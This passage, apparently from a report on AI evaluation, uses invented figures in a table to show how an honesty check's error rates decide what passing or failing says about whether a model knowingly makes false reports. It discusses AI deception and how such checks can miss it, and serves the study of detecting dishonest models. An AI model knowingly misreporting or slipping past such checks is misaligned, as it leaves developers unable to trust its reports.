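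How much a result should influence the release depends on both error rates. Suppose that, before the check, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model knowingly makes false reports, and that the check would wrongly block 5% of honest models. These invented figures give:

| Dishonest models the check would block | Chance of dishonesty if blocked | Chance of dishonesty if passed |
|---|---|---|
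| 65% | 59% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

Passing the check cuts the estimated chance of dishonesty by more than half in the first row but changes it almost not at all in the second. The developer doesn't know whether the new model is dishonest, so it can't tell from that model which row applies. Estimating the rate requires held-out models, and the quality of the estimate depends on how closely they resemble a model that became dishonest without anyone training it to.
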